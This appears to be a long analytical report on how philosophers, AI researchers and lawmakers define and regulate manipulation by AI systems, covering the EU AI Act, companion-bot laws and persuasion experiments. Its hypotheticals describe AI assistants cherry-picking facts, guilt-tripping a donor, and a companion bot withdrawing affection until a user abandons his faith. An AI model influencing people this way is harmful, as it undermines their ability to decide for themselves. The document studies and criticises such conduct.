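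The usual counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden are forms of obvious pressure. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) mentions nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. A teenager who nags her parents for a phone hides neither her method nor her aim. Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that someone who notices pressure can weigh it like any other consideration. On their account, if he gives in, he has acted on a bad reason, and if he can't resist, the pressure was coercion. This makes the definition consistent, but it also implies that an assistant could make someone miserable until he paid and still not have manipulated him.

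A second account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The clearest case would be a subliminal advert that made people buy a drink without thinking, if such adverts worked as well as people imagine. Taken strictly, this definition excludes nearly all everyday manipulation, because the person being manipulated still reasons. When a politician who isn't religious quotes scripture so that religious voters will think he shares their faith, he relies on them to draw that conclusion. The man with the inheritance also reasons about what he reads in all four conversations.

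A looser version of the test counts any influence that isn't rational as manipulation, which is too broad. It would include dressing well for an interview, which makes an impression that one day's clothes can't justify. It would also include appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask people to imagine how someone else feels, though few would call all such appeals manipulative. If the assistant asked the man to imagine being the parent of a child with malaria, it would appeal to his feelings, but it might also help him better understand what his money could do.

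In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and an emotion should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone away from these ideals as the manipulator understands them. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him suspicions that Iago knows are unfounded. The selective assistant manipulates the man if the charity's staff know that the full facts would give him a different impression.

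Noggle's account is also hard to apply to pressure. When a friend threatens to sulk, her target correctly believes that she will. In 2025 Noggle answered that such pressure works by making people give in against their better judgement, and that this is also a mistake. But some people give in because they have decided that avoiding the sulking is worth it.

A second difficulty is that, under this definition, whether someone is manipulating depends on their own view of which emotions and beliefs are appropriate. A preacher who sincerely thinks terror is the right response to his doctrine would not be manipulating the converts he terrifies. Some philosophers therefore ask whether the emotion or belief is faulty, whatever the manipulator thinks. This resolves the preacher's case, but someone then has to decide which fears are justified.

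In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. More recently, in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he writes that manipulation does not respect this capacity. He deliberately leaves "sufficiently" open in the earlier definition. A sign warning of deer is clearly acceptable and a subliminal advert clearly isn't, but a vivid presentation of a mortgage's advantages is borderline.

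Sunstein also describes cases that his definition may miss. People rightly make some judgements without deliberating, such as finding a food or a person attractive. A friend who used vivid pictures to change such a judgement could be manipulating them, even though the judgement never called for reflection. This gap matters for values because people don't reach all of them by reasoning. The man may love his sister without ever having deliberated about whether to. An assistant that weakened this love by repeatedly associating her with waste and failure would still do him a serious wrong.

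### Definitions written for AI

AI researchers have tried to break manipulation into measurable parts. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can check for this by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and looking for a route from the system's actions to its reward that passes through the person's state of mind. For the charity's assistant, such a route runs from its message to the man's guilt, then to his donation and the reward. A developer could remove that route by instead rewarding the assistant for answers that match a fixed key. But a system with an incentive doesn't necessarily act on it, and an untrained model with random settings could, by an extraordinary fluke, produce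 a perfect piece of manipulation without any incentive.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as part of reasoning or planning towards some objective. They define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and think manipulation probably requires some of it. Someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But Carroll and colleagues also ask how much the person would need to know. If they had to understand how developers train a chatbot, nearly everything a chatbot writes would be covert, because almost nobody understands that.

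Harm is hard to measure because researchers need something to compare the man with. They can't just use how he was before the conversation, since people change anyway, often for the better. One proposal is to estimate how his views would have developed without the assistant, but someone must decide what that means, since he might have talked to another chatbot or to his sister instead. Other researchers avoid the comparison by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. A tutoring program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more would then count as manipulation, even if the pupils had asked for it.

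*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by how a message works. An AI's output is rational persuasion if it is likely to change or reinforce people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulation if it is likely to do so by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making. A developer can apply this distinction without deciding what people ought to believe or do.

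El-Sayed and colleagues sort the methods into six groups and rank them by how likely each is to do harm through the process of persuasion itself. Deception and manipulative strategies, such as threats and guilt appeals, rank highest. Seeming human, building rapport and altering how choices appear (for example, by cherry-picking facts) are in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest, and they argue that good rational persuasion may even require it. For example, someone who wants a friend with a history of burnout to take a break should mention the burnout. They acknowledge that the ranking is inexact and that real conversations mix methods. A fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client about her body in the same session.

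### Intent in a trained model

Many definitions include intent because it separates manipulation from accident. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, favour including it for this reason. A court can investigate a human fundraiser's intent by reading his emails or questioning his colleagues. A trained model has no such record, because developers adjust billions of numbers until its replies earn higher rewards, and any expectations or aims it has are implicit in those numbers. The model may also write a guilt trip only because it learned from novels in which characters use them.

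Researchers have proposed definitions of intent that don't require a mind. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner suggest, roughly, that a system intended its action if it could have done something else and expected no alternative to serve its goals better. Henry Ashton, drawing on criminal law, asks whether the system had alternatives, foresaw the result, could observe it and benefited from it. Carroll and colleagues point out that both definitions are difficult to apply without access to the system's goals and its beliefs about the world, which language models don't store in a readable form.

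In the targeted version, the assistant's predictions about the man are in a separate model, and its goal is in the rule that picks the highest score. An inspector could read both, so intent would be easier to show than in the guilt version.

Carroll and colleagues describe another test, based on work by Zachary Kenton and others, that relies on behaviour. Investigators change what an action achieves and see whether the system adapts. For example, they could give the charity's assistant users who donate less when they feel guilty, and let it learn from the results. If it stopped using guilt and found another way to raise donations, the guilt was probably a means to an objective. If it carried on, it may only have been repeating a pattern, though the man would have felt just as guilty either way.

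Another approach considers the state of mind of the people responsible. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes using the designer's intention or, as in negligence, asking whether the harm was foreseeable. Some philosophers take a similar view of human manipulators. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator may only want to get his way and be reckless about how. Michael Klenk sees manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which someone uses a method without regard for whether it shows the other person real reasons. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he rejects Noggle's 1996 account, though he grants that it avoids counterexamples that defeated its rivals. Klenk's own test suits machines well, because an assistant that selects whatever raises donations does so whether or not the man gets good reasons.

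Other definitions leave out intent. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, a belief Google had never wanted him to form. This definition is useful for measuring influence, but it doesn't separate good influence from bad.

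Foreseeability seems the most practical substitute for intent. A charity that rewards an AI assistant for bringing in donations can predict that the assistant might learn to use guilt, and a regulator can ask whether the charity checked for this. Proving an intent to change someone's mind would not be enough to show manipulation, since an honest adviser who gives good reasons has the same intent.

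### How the definitions classify the four conversations

The table shows whether each conversation would count as manipulation under each definition.

| Definition | Balanced | Selective | Guilt | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | No, he can see it | Yes, unless he knows about the model of him |
| Bypassing reason, read strictly | No | No | No | No |
| Noggle's ideals (1996) | No | Yes, if the staff know the picture is distorted | Yes, if the staff think the guilt is excessive | Probably not |
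| Capacity for reflection (Sunstein) | No | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Klenk's carelessness | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Four elements (Carroll and colleagues) | No | Probably, if he is worse off | Probably not, it isn't covert | Probably, if he is worse off |
| Mechanism (El-Sayed and colleagues) | No | Yes, cherry-picking | Yes, stirring up negative emotion | No, personalisation |

The balanced version is the only one all the definitions agree on. They nearly agree on the selective version, which only the strict reading of bypassing reason clearly excludes. They disagree about guilt mostly because they differ on whether manipulation has to be hidden. A lawmaker could avoid that disagreement by naming both concealment and emotional pressure, as the philosopher Joel Rudinow did in 1978 when he defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Adding another item to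 the definition can't settle the targeted version.

### Accurate arguments chosen for their effect

The targeted version is the hardest because the arguments are accurate, the man can think them over, and he knows the main reasons to keep the money. The objection is to how the assistant chose the arguments. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". The targeted assistant does this even when the reasons are good, because it would pass over a stronger argument for a weaker one that was more likely to persuade him.

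But people who know each other do something similar. A friend who wants the man to give might mention that his aunt once nursed malaria patients, because she knows he'll care. Few people would call her a manipulator. One difference is that she probably thinks the fact is relevant to his decision. She might also remind him how much he worries about his sister, whereas the assistant mentions his sister only in a flat sentence, because it is scored on whether he gives, not on how well he decides.

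A simple calculation shows what this kind of selection could achieve. Suppose there are 20 accurate arguments for giving. Each moves people 2 points on average on a 100-point scale, but its effect varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 3 points. An argument picked at random moves the man 2 points. If the effects are independent and follow a bell curve, and the assistant can predict them perfectly, the best of the 20 will on average move him

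2 + 1.87 × 3 ≈ 7.6 points

where 1.87 is how many standard deviations above average the highest of 20 random draws typically falls. If there were also 20 accurate arguments for keeping the money, with the same spread, his bank's assistant could move him 7.6 points the other way. Most of his change of mind would then reflect whose assistant he had talked to. Current systems probably can't predict nearly this well. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, personal details added less than half a point to persuasion.

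For some users, the arguments that raise donations most will be the same ones a fair adviser would choose. The targeted and balanced conversations could then be identical word for word, even though the balanced one came from an attempt to help and the targeted one from a rule that would have dropped any argument that didn't raise donations. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to see the rule that chose the arguments. This is why rules on what developers train and select for can cover this case more easily than rules on what an assistant may write.

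Whether the man would accept the targeted version if he knew about it matters more than whether it counts as "manipulation". Some people would be happy for an assistant to find the argument that suits them, as pupils are when a teacher finds the right example. They would have more reason to object if the assistant looked for such arguments for only one side.

### Why value questions are harder

If the man's question were whether bed nets prevent malaria, researchers could compare his final belief with the evidence. They could test the targeted assistant on thousands of people and see whether those people ended up better informed. If so, the way the assistant chose its arguments would be much less worrying. Noggle's ideal for belief is truth, which in such a case is the same standard for everyone.

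No similar comparison exists for how much he owes to strangers and how much to his sister. In the guilt version, Noggle's 1996 test depends only on whether the charity's staff think the guilt is excessive, so it would clear staff who sincerely believe the man should feel it. If the test is instead whether the guilt fits the situation, someone who believes that well-off people have a duty to give will think it does, while someone who puts family first will think it excessive. To decide whether the assistant manipulated him, they would first have to settle the moral question he was asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that making someone feel guilty about planning something seriously immoral may not be manipulation at all.

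Harm raises the same difficulty. If the conversation changes what the man cares about, the gift may count as harmful by his old values or his new ones, but not both. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve. They concede that this doesn't avoid value judgements, because it may be wrong to respect some of the wishes people express.

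Hidden influence and cherry-picking are easier to judge, because researchers don't have to take sides on charity to establish what the man knew and what the assistant left out. Even so, someone has to decide which omissions matter. Leaving out the charity's surplus matters on almost any view, but people who disagree about family duty will also disagree about whether the assistant should have mentioned his sister.

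### Vague standards in law

Lawyers may answer that courts can act before philosophers agree on a definition of manipulation. Courts have enforced rules against fraud and undue influence for centuries, though the boundaries of both are vague.

The comparison with fraud helps least. A fraud case usually starts from a false or misleading statement, which a court can compare with the facts. The assistant tells the man nothing false in any version. Only the selective version resembles fraud, because its omissions make the rest misleading.

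The legal doctrine of undue influence is closer to manipulation. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood in England and gave most of her property to its head. The sisterhood's rules discouraged members from seeking outside advice. The Court of Appeal held that undue influence had made the gift reversible, but the woman lost because she had waited about six years after leaving to ask for it back. The judges did not need to find that the head had lied to her. If a court finds a relationship of trust and a gift that ordinary motives don't explain, it expects the recipient to show that the giver decided freely, for instance after independent advice.

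A court could treat the inheritance in much the same way. If the man had relied on the charity's assistant for months and then given the charity half of what he had, the charity might have to show that he had talked to someone else first. This would work for all four conversations, including the targeted one, without the judge having to define manipulation. It may also be possible to act without proving intent, as British regulators can against market manipulation, although American law requires that proof.

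The reply is much weaker when only the man's values change. A court can order the charity to return £100,000, but if the assistant has only convinced him that he owes more to strangers than to his sister, there is no gift for a judge to reverse. He may also have no complaint, since he now agrees with the assistant. Personalisation adds a practical problem, because courts often ask how a reasonable person would have understood an advert. The legal scholar Lauren Willis, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, argues that this test fails when a company aims a message at one individual at one moment of the day.

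In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), Sunstein supports a moral right against manipulation but warns that a legal right could be too vague and too broad. He would start by banning the most egregious practices. The philosopher Anne Barnhill similarly suggests asking which feature of an influence people object to, and whether that feature is a problem, instead of arguing about the word "manipulation". Lawmakers could then ban threats and false claims of expertise without a complete theory. They would still have to decide separately whether to restrict accurate arguments that an AI chose for their effect.

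### Agreement between raters and classifiers

Enforcing even a short list of banned practices requires detecting them, and no company could employ enough people to read every chat. El-Sayed and colleagues propose using AI classifiers. A developer could give a language model their definitions and ask it to flag manipulation, or train one on between 100 and 10,000 labelled examples. They warn that someone determined to produce manipulative text could exploit a model that had seen only a few examples, and they leave implementation to later work.

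Jiang and colleagues' detector told exploitative sales pushes from ordinary salesmanship with 83% accuracy. This is the closest figure to a measure of how often two people reading the same chat would both call it manipulative, but it only measures agreement with the study's own labels. It also doesn't show how well a classifier would do on conversations about values, where labelers may disagree.

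Simple agreement rates can also mislead. Suppose two people each flag 10% of conversations as manipulative and give the same answer on 90% of them. This sounds impressive, but they would agree on 82% by chance, because most conversations are harmless and both would usually pass them. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieve:

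κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With these numbers, each person flags only half of the conversations that the other flags. A company that trained its classifier on one person's labels would block many replies that the other thought were fine.

Some of this disagreement may come from careful raters using different definitions. One rater who looks for hidden influence and another who follows El-Sayed and colleagues' list would both pass the balanced conversation and flag the selective one. Given the full facts about how the assistant worked, they would disagree about the guilt and targeted versions. Researchers would learn more by asking raters separate questions, such as whether the assistant left out an important fact or used guilt, before asking for an overall verdict. They could then see whether the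 raters noticed different things or meant different things by "manipulative".

Users are not ideal judges either. Carroll and colleagues note that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes, and that people may be wrong about how the system works. Better questions wouldn't help raters identify the targeted version if they saw only the conversation. When its wording matches that of the balanced version, two raters may agree that neither is manipulative without knowing how the assistant chose what to say.

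## How laws against manipulation define and police it

Lawmakers have begun to regulate manipulation, although philosophers have not settled what it is. The European Union has banned some AI manipulation since February 2025, and California, New York and China now regulate companion chatbots. Most of these laws apply only where manipulation threatens another kind of harm, usually to a person's health or finances, so they mostly don't cover an AI that changes what people value without causing such harm.

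### The EU's ban, clause by clause

*AI Act*, the European Commission's online guide to the law, lists harmful manipulation first among the nine forbidden practices. The ban is in Article 5(1)(a). To use it against a company, a regulator has to establish all four of its elements: a forbidden technique, a distortion of behaviour, an impaired decision and significant harm.

The technique must be either subliminal, such as an image shown too briefly to notice, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The European Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, traces the wider wording to amendments from the European Parliament. One example in the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to cheat someone.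 The Act's preamble also mentions techniques that people notice but can't resist, so the manipulation needn't be hidden. The charity assistant that keeps returning to dying children could therefore qualify, although it falls outside Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition.

FPF reads the ban as applying even when nobody intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. It makes an allowance for providers whose systems manipulate only incidentally and who have taken suitable precautions. This is close to asking whether the provider could have foreseen the manipulation. A company that trains a therapy chatbot on thumbs-up ratings could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable, now that Williams and colleagues have published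 what happened when they did the same.

The system must also have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, so a regulator can prove whichever is easier. Training records might show the objective, and an experiment on users might show the effect.

The distortion has to work by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. Nobody can rerun one person's year without the chatbot, but a regulator could compare groups. Suppose 30% of the people who talk to the charity's assistant give money, and 20% of those who talk to a neutral one do. If the charity's assistant put nobody off giving, the share of its donors who gave because of it is

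(30 − 20) / 30 ≈ 33%

The regulator couldn't tell which third of the donors these were. It might not need to, since the clause also protects groups. But the comparison would show only that the assistant changed decisions. Good reasons can also change decisions, so the regulator would still need evidence of how the assistant changed them.

Finally, the decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. The Commission includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe it is and whether it can be undone. In one of its examples, a well-being chatbot pushes users into exercising without rest or water. It thinks the ban doesn't cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. Bublitz and Merkel would object to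 this second chatbot if its users hadn't agreed to the technique.

The guidelines also exclude ordinary persuasion, in which a system is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to choose. Personalised advertising isn't manipulative in itself, and the Act's preamble exempts lawful medical treatment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act's general exceptions, including the one for national security, also apply to the forbidden practices. An intelligence service that used AI to change citizens' loyalties might therefore fall outside the ban. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the guidelines are not binding, so courts may read the clause differently.

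### A change of faith without measurable harm

Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion bot every evening. The bot replies coldly whenever he mentions prayer and warmly again when he drops the subject. After six months he has stopped going to church and no longer believes in God. He sleeps well, keeps his job and says he is content.

Withdrawing affection to punish talk of a topic is probably a manipulative technique, even if the bot learned it by accident. The man's behaviour has changed, since he no longer goes to services. If he had lost his faith but kept going for the choir, a regulator would struggle to point to any changed behaviour or decision. One could also fairly argue that fear of losing the bot's affection impaired his judgement. But he has suffered none of the harms the Commission lists, so the ban almost certainly doesn't cover what the bot did to him.

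His lawyer could argue that losing control over his convictions is itself a significant harm. The preamble's list of harms is open-ended, and one purpose of the Act is to protect fundamental rights, which include freedom of thought. But the clause already requires an impaired decision. If the impairment also counted as the harm, the harm requirement would add nothing, and courts are reluctant to read a law that way. They would probably require a further harm, such as depression or a ruinous gift to an atheist charity, so the clause gives him more protection against losing his savings than against losing his religion.

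The woman whose chatbot steered her back to eating meat is in the same position. Hens are harmed as a result, but the clause counts only harm to persons. A related ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It wouldn't help either of them, because it also requires significant harm. The Commission doesn't consider loneliness alone a vulnerability of this kind, since anyone can be lonely, though the main ban may cover a system that exploits it.

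*Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (Boine, 2025), a doctoral thesis in law, argues that the ban covers too little because EU law rests on mistaken assumptions about human rationality and free will. It uses AI companions to illustrate the resulting harm. The church example supports this argument. If the law assumes that people normally decide for themselves and that manipulation is occasional and visibly harmful, it will miss an influence that operates every evening and leaves its target content.

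The harm requirement does, however, keep officials from having to decide whether the man's loss of faith was genuine, a power the families in *Riera Blume* claimed over their relatives. Lawmakers could also avoid this by banning particular techniques regardless of their result. For example, a rule that no companion bot may threaten to withdraw its affection would protect believers and atheists alike, and an inspector could enforce it without asking what anyone now believes.

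The ban has not yet produced a prominent case. Since August 2025 regulators have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but many governments missed that month's deadline for naming the authorities that would impose the fines. Regulators have also had other laws that are easier to use because they don't require proof of manipulation. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, €5 million because it had no proper legal basis for using people's data and no effective age checks.

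### Article 50 and ChatGPT's designation

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires disclosure without any proof of harm. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-made text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect, although lawmakers gave systems already on the market extra time to comply. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. The same goes for AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

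Organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. The Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so this duty does not cover a bot that infers from typed messages when a user is lonely. Article 50 also does not require a company to reveal who pays for an answer or what it rewarded the system for.

ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, may achieve more. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that on 31 August the European Commission added ChatGPT to the services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which face the strictest duties. The Commission classed it as a search engine and gave OpenAI four months to comply, so the duties start around the end of December. OpenAI will have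 to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses, including those to users' mental well-being, elections and fundamental rights.

This duty comes closer to covering the man's case than the ban does. Freedom of thought is a fundamental right in the EU, and the duty concerns risks across a whole service, so nobody has to find a user who was harmed. A regulator could ask whether ChatGPT pushes people's religious or moral views in one direction, and what OpenAI has done about it. The DSA also requires yearly independent audits and lets approved researchers request data. If ChatGPT shows adverts in the EU, OpenAI will have to publish a searchable archive of them that names who paid. The audits and data might show whether the adverts affected ChatGPT's answers, which the archive can't.

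But OpenAI will write the first assessment itself, and it has some freedom to choose its remedies. It could also argue that a conversation about God is not a search. Another drawback of the classification is that the DSA's own ban on manipulative interfaces applies only to online platforms, not search engines. Companion apps with fewer users will escape the extra duties. Lena-Maria Boswald of the German think tank Interface expected the decision to influence what regulators demand of every large generative AI system in the EU.

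### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act. According to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the law would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and the 27 sets of national rules that implement it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply a year after that text entered into force.

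Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this would close a gap left by the DSA, since the rule would apply to every business with a website or app. An accompanying blacklist would ban certain practices in all cases, and the Commission could extend it without a new law. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, counts ten such practices, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A companion bot that pleads with users to stay every time they say goodnight might well be doing the latter. It is less clear whether a chatbot's messages count as part of its interface.

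Article 17 concerns addictive features, which include endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and some interactions with AI. Companies would generally have to let people switch these features off. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, another recent proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

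The rules on AI agents, software that can make contracts for its user, are stricter. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 26 would let the consumer choose, on first use, whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none. She could change her choice at any time. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get her confirmation, even if she had chosen to confirm none. The analysis calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". It is weaker than the duty Balkin proposed, because the provider may still serve the merchant as long as it asks the consumer first. It is also much easier to check, since an inspector can test whether the agent stops for confirmation before making a sponsored contract.

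None of these rules were written with moral or religious views in mind. The European Commission limits the new rules to practices that businesses direct at consumers, so they normally wouldn't cover a canvassing bot run by a political party or a government. Article 26 applies only when an agent makes a contract. It would therefore require an assistant paid by a meat producer to disclose the payment if it ordered the producer's chicken, but not if it only talked about hens.

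The proposal might still reach some changes of values indirectly. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Suppose the companion bot turned the man against his church because the choir took up two of his evenings. A regulator could challenge the coldness as an unfair way of keeping him on the app. If the challenge succeeded, the bot would have to stop, though the law would be protecting his time and subscription fees rather than his values.

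In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), the technology industry association CCIA complains that the proposal duplicates existing law just after the Commission promised to cut red tape. SMEunited, which represents small firms, makes a similar complaint in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) and expects legal uncertainty and higher costs. They have a point about duplication, because one conversation with ChatGPT could fall under the AI Act, the DSA and the new law, with different authorities in charge. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights group EDRi and wants a stronger law, also asks for more clarity about how these laws relate.

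Her main objection is that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn addictive features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Yet in its consultation, 58% of supporters of EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. She expects the off switches to become as tiresome as cookie banners, and worries that companies will cite them as a defence for manipulation. Other critics, quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), accuse the Commission of choosing to "bow to the tech bros".

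An off switch is a particularly poor remedy for dependence on a companion bot, since someone who dreads the bot's disapproval is unlikely to switch it off. The proposal would recognise that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, which Sibony and colleagues welcome, but only where those circumstances are grave enough to impair the person's judgement. Ordinary loneliness may not meet that test. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on such adverts doesn't contain one.

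### Companion chatbots in the United States and China

American states have regulated companion bots mainly in response to suicides. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a lasting human relationship. Operators must have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. They must also tell every user that the bot isn't human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that.

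California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a similar procedure for suicidal users and to disclose that the bot is an AI wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise. Users the operator knows are minors get a reminder every three hours to take a break, and some protection from sexual content. An early draft would also have made operators take reasonable steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals, which keep people playing slot machines. That provision was the most relevant to emotional dependence, but legislators removed it.

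Neither law would have helped the man keep his faith, because he wasn't suicidal and knew the bot was a machine. The labels that Gallegos and colleagues tested didn't make AI messages less persuasive, so a reminder every three hours may do little against persuasion either. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, argue that these laws treat people who form relationships with AI as deluded. In their view, such users often fully understand what they are talking to, and some would otherwise have nobody to talk to. This is a fair criticism of the reminders, but it applies much less to the suicide procedures, which don't depend on what the user thinks the bot is.

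Bye and Kuhlmann report that China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services prohibit companies from engineering dependence, and that major platforms responded by removing their companion features, which cut millions of users off from the conversations they had built up. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce dependence. This provision comes closer than any other in these laws to banning belief-change objectives, because it concerns what the company was trying to build.

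The same draft told providers to use training data that reflects "core socialist values". Chinese users may therefore have better protection than European users against companies that want to make them dependent, but no protection against a government that wants to influence their beliefs.

In the table, the penalties for China come from the 2025 draft.

| Law | Who is protected | From what | What a regulator or claimant must prove | Penalty |
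|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Anyone in the EU | Manipulative, deceptive or subliminal AI | Technique, distorted behaviour, impaired decision, and actual or likely significant harm | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People who deal with AI or see AI-made content | Not knowing that it is AI | A missing notice, mark or label | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
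| Digital Services Act, as applied to ChatGPT | ChatGPT's users and the public in the EU | Risks to well-being, rights and elections, among others | Poor assessment or reduction of those risks | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Consumers in the EU | Manipulative interfaces, addictive features, undisclosed conflicts of interest in AI agents | Breach of a specific rule, or a practice likely to manipulate consumers | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles |
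| California, SB 243 | Users of companion bots, especially minors | Mistaking a bot for a human, self-harm, sexual content for minors | For a private lawsuit, a violation that injured the claimant | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
| New York, companion law | Users of companion bots | Forgetting that the bot isn't human, self-harm | A missing notice or procedure | Up to $15,000 a day |
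| China, 2026 rules | Users of human-like AI services | Engineered emotional dependence | A forbidden design goal or practice | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

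## How much AI persuasion changes beliefs and values

Laws against manipulation matter more if AI can change many people's minds. In experiments with paid participants, AI now changes minds better than champion debaters do. Outside those experiments, researchers have struggled to find much effect, and few have studied values.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, compared AI models with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026). The four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. The researchers preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting data so that they couldn't pick the most favorable analysis afterwards.

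Three of the experiments were about British policy issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a stance, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or a leading model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't say which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

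The researchers tried to give the humans a fair chance. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks to prepare, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
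| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI shifted participants' views by about 13 points. Among those who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In coaching, the human debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but this didn't reliably improve their results.

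The AI was more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it wrote more. It sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

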